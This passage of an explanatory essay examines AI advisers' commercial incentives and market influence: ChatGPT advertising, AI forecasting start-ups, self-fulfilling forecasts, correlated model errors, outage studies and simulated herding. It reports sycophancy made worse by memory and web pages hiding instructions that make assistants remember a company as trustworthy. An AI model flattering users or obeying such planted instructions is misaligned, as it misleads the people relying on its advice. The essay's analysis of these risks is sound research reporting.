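This is a real argument for personalised assistants, which people often criticise as tools for manipulation. But a company that knows a user well can also flatter them more effectively. OpenAI noted in its account of the GPT-4o episode that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

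### Who pays for the advice?

Subscriptions give a company a reason to keep its users satisfied enough to renew, but no direct reason to prolong their conversations, because a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee costs more to serve the more they talk. With advertising, a company can earn more from longer conversations, since they provide more chances to show an ad. Advertising also lets companies with something to sell pay for the user's attention, as borrowers pay for their own credit ratings under the issuer-pays model.

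OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT for American users with free accounts or the $8-a-month Go plan. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). The ads began on 9 February, when OpenAI (2026) promised that ChatGPT's answers would stay independent and unbiased. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that by October the ad system covered 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, five times as many as in late August.

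In early December, OpenAI's finance chief said that ads were earning money at a rate of $3 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) points out that this followed the Cyber Monday shopping rush, and that the rate before the holidays was $2 billion. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even the higher rate comes to only about $3 per user per year, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. For now, OpenAI would lose far more from a subscriber who left because the answers seemed biased than it earns from a typical user's ads. But ads are most of what it can earn from people who will never subscribe.

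OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) states that ads are clearly labelled and separate from the answers, and don't influence them. If so, an advertiser can't buy a recommendation. But most advertisers' campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or on results such as purchases, so OpenAI has a reason to prefer conversations that end with the user buying something. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model also interprets what users want over several messages and runs the auction for the ads. Rival advertisers' biases may cancel out, like those of the drug companies, but every advertiser would rather the user bought something than nothing.

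Some competitors have tried to make the absence of ads a selling point. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. The AI search company Perplexity started testing ads in 2024 but moved away from them in early 2026 because its executives feared that users would stop trusting its answers. A company that forgoes ads needs enough paying customers to do without the ad revenue.

Sellers can also try to influence an assistant without paying its developer. Many now hire consultants to rewrite their websites so that AI systems will recommend them, as they once did for search engines. Some of this is harmless, such as publishing clearer product information. But in February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had hidden instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. A user who clicked one could unknowingly tell their assistant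 to remember the company as a trustworthy source. The developer gains nothing from these hidden instructions and has good reason to block them, but it might be slower to fix a bias that brings in revenue.

Sellers can adapt their prices to an AI adviser as well. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulated a market in which an AI buyer chose between two sellers' subscriptions with complicated fees. The buyer picked the best offer 84% of the time when it had a calculator, and 69% of the time when it instead received a verified total price for each offer. Ning then worked out which prices and descriptions the sellers would have an incentive to choose. In the worst case, consumers gained 33 units with the calculator and 53 with the verified totals. The buyer made fewer mistakes with the calculator, but sellers could profit more from those it did make. The result is uncertain, because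 the difference ranged from 34 units in favour of the verified totals to 13 against when Ning varied the mix of subscriptions. But a company that tested both versions of the buyer only on a fixed list of offers would have chosen the calculator without learning that sellers' responses could reverse the ranking.

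## Could AI advisers move the events they advise on?

A credit rating can move a bond's price because thousands of investors see it. An AI adviser answers each client privately, so it can move a price only if many clients get similar answers and act on them.

### Who sells AI forecasts?

By mid-2026 several start-ups, including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, had built AI systems specifically for forecasting. These are usually leading general-purpose models with added software that guides them through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. The system estimated the chance at 7%, and Preseen's system estimated it at 8.8%. A team of top human forecasters might take weeks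 and charge tens of thousands of dollars, so AI makes it practical to consult a forecaster about much smaller decisions.

One founder told the blog that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, and FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%. At fair odds, any betting strategy has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. Luck would be a poor explanation if only a few people had tried, but many people run trading bots, and those who lose money have little reason to report it.

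Bots look less impressive in contests against people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and its team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots every time, though one win could have been chance. More recent results are closer. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third, though partway through the summer contest it was 40th. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best bots were slightly behind the best professionals in July and would catch up in about six months. Preseen's bot had already beaten every human in a separate contest about financial markets.

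The profits and the contest results are compatible. To make money on Kalshi, a bot only has to forecast better than the people it bets against, and it can check hundreds of markets a week. The founder who made $2 million said he couldn't do it again because his system had already taken most of the easy money.

A company that trades on its forecasts has a reason to keep them secret, and a secret forecast can affect events only through the company's own actions. Forecasts for customers can have a wider effect. The blog's author also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system put the chance at 1% and Preseen's at 2.2%. The author's movement was putting money and energy into such a treaty, and the author felt some alarm at the low figures but did not give up. If enough supporters did give up, the treaty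 would become less likely and the forecasts would seem accurate.

### How many followers does it take?

Suppose an AI adviser predicts that a small company's share price will rise by 10% next month, although nothing about the company has changed. Buyers who follow the advice spend 50% more on the shares than they had planned. Suppose also that the price rises by 0.5% for every 1% increase in total spending on the shares.

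| Buyers who follow the advice | Increase in total spending | Increase in price |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% |

An adviser with 2% of buyers as customers barely moves the price, so its baseless forecast looks foolish, but the same forecast comes true exactly for an adviser with 40%. Customers comparing the two records would conclude that the larger adviser forecasts better, and more of them would choose it. The price would probably fall back once the extra buying stopped, but a record covering only the first month wouldn't include that.

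In practice, other investors would notice that the shares had become expensive and sell. This selling limits the effect for large companies, whose shares are easy to trade. It limits the effect less for small companies or for houses, which nobody can sell quickly in large numbers.

Performative power is a measure of how far a provider can shift outcomes. Let z(u) be what happens to person u if the provider leaves its system alone, and z_f(u) what happens if it makes some change f. Then, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define it,

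performative power = the largest value, over all changes f, of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here dist measures how far apart the two outcomes are, and E is the expected value. If a change affects only the provider's own users, the provider's power is proportional to the share of people who use it. In the share-price example, everyone who trades faces the new price, and the adviser's power over that price is 0.5% when 2% of buyers use it and 10% when 40% do. Performative power also limits how much a forecaster can gain by steering, so a provider with none can improve its accuracy only by learning.

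Market share is only a rough guide to this power. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that market share counts people who hardly use a service the same as those who rely on it. Power also depends on how easily users can switch. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most power, and two providers whose services are perfect substitutes have none, because users would leave either one as soon as it made them worse off. That result is less reassuring for AI advice, because users won't switch away from bad advice if they don't recognise it as bad. A provider also has more power if it can personalise its predictions.

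It is hard to say how close AI advisers are to 40%. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites a survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. One provider had about 80% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. But these investors ask about different shares on different days, and many presumably ignore some of the answers, so far fewer than 22% probably follow the same advice at the same time.

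### When ten advisers act like one

Suppose ten advisers each have 4% of the buyers. If only one of them predicts the 10% rise, the price goes up by 1%. If all ten predict it, the price goes up by 10%, just as it would with a single dominant adviser. A regulator who measured each adviser's power separately would miss most of the effect.

AI models do tend to make the same mistakes. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, combining them reduces error about as much as combining

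N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten copies of the same model in a simulated prediction market. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, so the ten were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% for one model working alone. Errors by different models had a correlation of about 0.40, which makes ten of them worth 2.2.

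*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher correlation of 0.77 between different models. By the formula above, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, slightly fewer than the paper's figure of 1.3. The paper describes this uniformity as in place but "not yet activated", because the human forecasters on Metaculus were still much more accurate than the models it tested.

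As with stock analysts, these correlations probably overstate how similar the advice is, because they include shared surprises. Suppose two forecasters judge a series of events that each have a 50% chance, and each misjudges that chance by about 27 percentage points, independently of the other. Their errors, measured against the outcomes, would still have a correlation of about 0.77, because the same outcomes surprise both.

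Whether AI advice moves prices depends more on how much the advice agrees than on whether the advisers share errors. Kohli cites research that found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' readings of market sentiment. Kohli estimates that if one provider has 80% of users, the advice behaves like that of about two independent advisers, however many clients there are. Spreading clients evenly over a huge number of providers would raise this only to 3.5. The estimate assumes that 40% of the variation in advice comes from the client's own circumstances and that almost half of the rest is common to every model. Sycophancy might reduce the problem, because advice would vary more if advisers mostly told clients what they already believed.

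### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

An outage is close to an experiment because it removes the advice for reasons usually unrelated to the stock market. Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue of Singapore Management University studied eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10%. That is a surprisingly large drop for a service less than a year old, and with only eight outages, the estimate could owe a lot to chance.

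The details fit the idea that investors were using ChatGPT to understand news. Trading volume fell noticeably only about 30 minutes into an outage, so few people can have been using ChatGPT to place orders directly. The fall was sharper for companies that had published news that day, and larger among professional investors than small ones.

In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied small investors during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. For 2,340 stocks, she compared each five-minute period during an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%. Stocks also moved together less. The strongest common pattern explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times. The market-wide part of volatility fell by 27.5%.

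These results suggest that ChatGPT was leading investors to trade alike, but a 5.6% fall in small investors' trading seems too small to explain a drop of more than a quarter in market-wide volatility. The study has more than 1.5 million observations of individual stocks, but only 21 outages from which to estimate effects on the whole market.

Calmer prices could also mean that fewer well-informed people were trading, which is how Cheng and his co-authors interpret them. They think ChatGPT's benefits to investors may outweigh its risks. Xiaoxue He's best evidence for overreaction is that, when ChatGPT was available, prices fell further in the minutes after heavy selling by small investors and recovered within days. The pattern was weaker during outages. But several of these estimates are only weakly significant, and prices did not similarly reverse after heavy buying.

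Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted about four weeks in 2023, provides a longer test. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, whereas in Xiaoxue He's study it narrowed slightly during outages. Investors may manage well without ChatGPT for an afternoon but be worse off after a month without the analysis it helps to produce.

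Profits don't show whether advice was accurate or self-fulfilling. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 3–5% more a year than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk. The advice may have been accurate, or other investors may have pushed prices up by buying the same shares soon afterwards on similar advice.

Studies of outages also miss some of AI's influence. *AIDA* (2026) combined a list of 5,868 AI outages with records of automated cryptocurrency trading. Outages delayed the launch of new trading programs, but those already running carried on as before. AI may have helped write many of the running programs, so its influence on trading could continue during an outage.

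None of these studies shows a particular forecast causing the outcome it predicted. An outage removes all answers at once, good and bad, whether they advise buying or selling.

### Herds and bubbles in simulations

Researchers can observe every decision in a simulated market. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran 13 experiments, each with a different language model. They adapted a well-known study of people choosing unfamiliar songs. Each AI agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently. Others could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and some of these also saw the most popular songs listed first.

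Seeing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from what it chose without them. On average they moved about nine times as far as people's choices had in the original study, or four times as far when the list was in order of popularity. Among people, songs with undeserved early success tended to lose ground later in 15 of 16 groups, but the AI agents showed no reliable tendency to correct themselves.

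More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when the songs were listed by popularity. Today's best models are more capable still, so they may herd less than the averages suggest. The comparison with people is also rough, because people listened to the songs and the models only read the words. A song also has no correct value, unlike the asset in Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, where models herded less than people.

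In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had twenty copies of a model trade a share that paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round, while cash earned 5% interest. The share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, throughout. On average across the models, prices rose above 14 and then fell back, as in similar experiments with people. The agents tended to expect recent price rises to continue, and their buying pushed prices up further.

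But the models differed greatly. The typical gap between the price and the true value was almost 11 with Llama 3.1 70B and about 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. When a market mixed two models, its gap often fell between those of the two models alone, but in some mixed markets the sensible traders failed to restrain the others. Ouyang and Sui could also shrink the bubbles by telling agents to avoid particular biases. The markets had no human traders, and the agents couldn't borrow shares to bet on a fall, which is one way real investors limit bubbles.

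Kohli's simulation is closer to how people might use AI advice. It models clients whose AI advisers invest for them and automatically cut risk when markets become volatile. The more money the advisers managed, the worse the largest sell-offs became. If they had held 10% of the market in 2020, they would have deepened that year's crash by about 8.6 percentage points. Spreading clients across more AI providers made almost no difference, because the automatic selling rules caused the damage. Varying those rules, slowing down trades and limiting trading in a crisis together reduced the largest sell-offs by 63%.

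This is a useful warning against assuming that more AI companies would make markets safer. But it depends on Kohli's assumption that the advisers' opinions mostly move money from one share to another. If many advisers told their clients to sell all their shares, similarity between models could matter much more.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, give a formula for the feedback. If each 1% fall in prices leads to AI-driven selling that causes a further fall of r%, the total fall is 1/(1 − r) times the original one. They estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes losses 18–54% larger. But they infer the share of investors using AI from the increased similarity between funds' holdings, which could have other causes. They also acknowledge that their estimate of the feedback doesn't establish causation, which would require an outside disruption to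 AI predictions.

### The Citrini sell-off

On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It described a scenario in which AI agents replaced huge numbers of office workers by 2028, wiping out consumer spending and setting off a financial crisis. The next day the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Dow by 1.7%. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called the scenario the primary reason for the selling, but noted that Citrini had said it wasn't a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the scenario might have been a partial cause.

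There were other reasons to sell that day. President Trump had just increased tariffs, and 2 News' *Financial Markets Wall Street* (2026) mentions this before AI in explaining the fall. Investors had also been worried about AI for weeks. Choe's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell by 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before the scenario appeared. The timing on the Monday also makes it less clear that the scenario caused the fall. Sosnick (2026), of Interactive Brokers, noted that the index opened roughly flat and briefly rose, although the scenario had been public since the day before.

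The falls in individual companies' share prices are more suggestive, but some have other explanations too. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) includes IBM, which fell by 13%, among its examples. But City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* links that fall to a tool Anthropic announced the same day for working with COBOL, an old programming language that still runs on many of IBM's machines. DoorDash and American Express are better evidence, because the scenario had described how AI agents could take business from delivery and payment companies, and a COBOL tool didn't threaten either company.

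The scenario probably contributed to some of these falls, but nobody has shown that it caused the market-wide fall. A better test would compare minute-by-minute share prices for the companies it named and similar ones it didn't. This would still be imperfect because Citrini presumably chose companies that already looked vulnerable. A fall in share prices also wouldn't show that the scenario had made mass unemployment or a financial crisis more likely.

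### The missing records

To find out whether AI advice changed an outcome, researchers would need to know what the adviser told people and what they did next. AI companies have records of the conversations, while brokers and shops have records of what people traded or bought. Xiaoxue He had neither people's conversations with ChatGPT nor the trades of individual accounts. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, did have the answers an AI service gave investors. More positive answers coincided with unusually high returns on the same day, but the answers could have reflected good news that was already raising prices.

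Even complete records might not be enough to measure a forecast's effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that if a system's forecast follows smoothly and predictably from the facts, researchers may be unable to separate the forecast's effect from the effect of the facts. Some randomness in the forecasts solves this. Language models' answers often vary by chance already, so researchers could compare what people did after receiving different answers to the same question.

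This comparison would show the effect on each person's choice but not on a price, because everyone in a market faces the same price whichever answer they received. To measure the effect on prices, an AI company would have to vary its advice between whole markets, for example by sounding more optimistic about house prices in some towns than in others, and its customers might reasonably object to that.

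Kohli suggests a more modest step, in which investment platforms share only their clients' total buying and selling, using encryption to protect individuals. Regulators could then see when AI-advised clients were all selling at once, though not what the advisers had told those clients.
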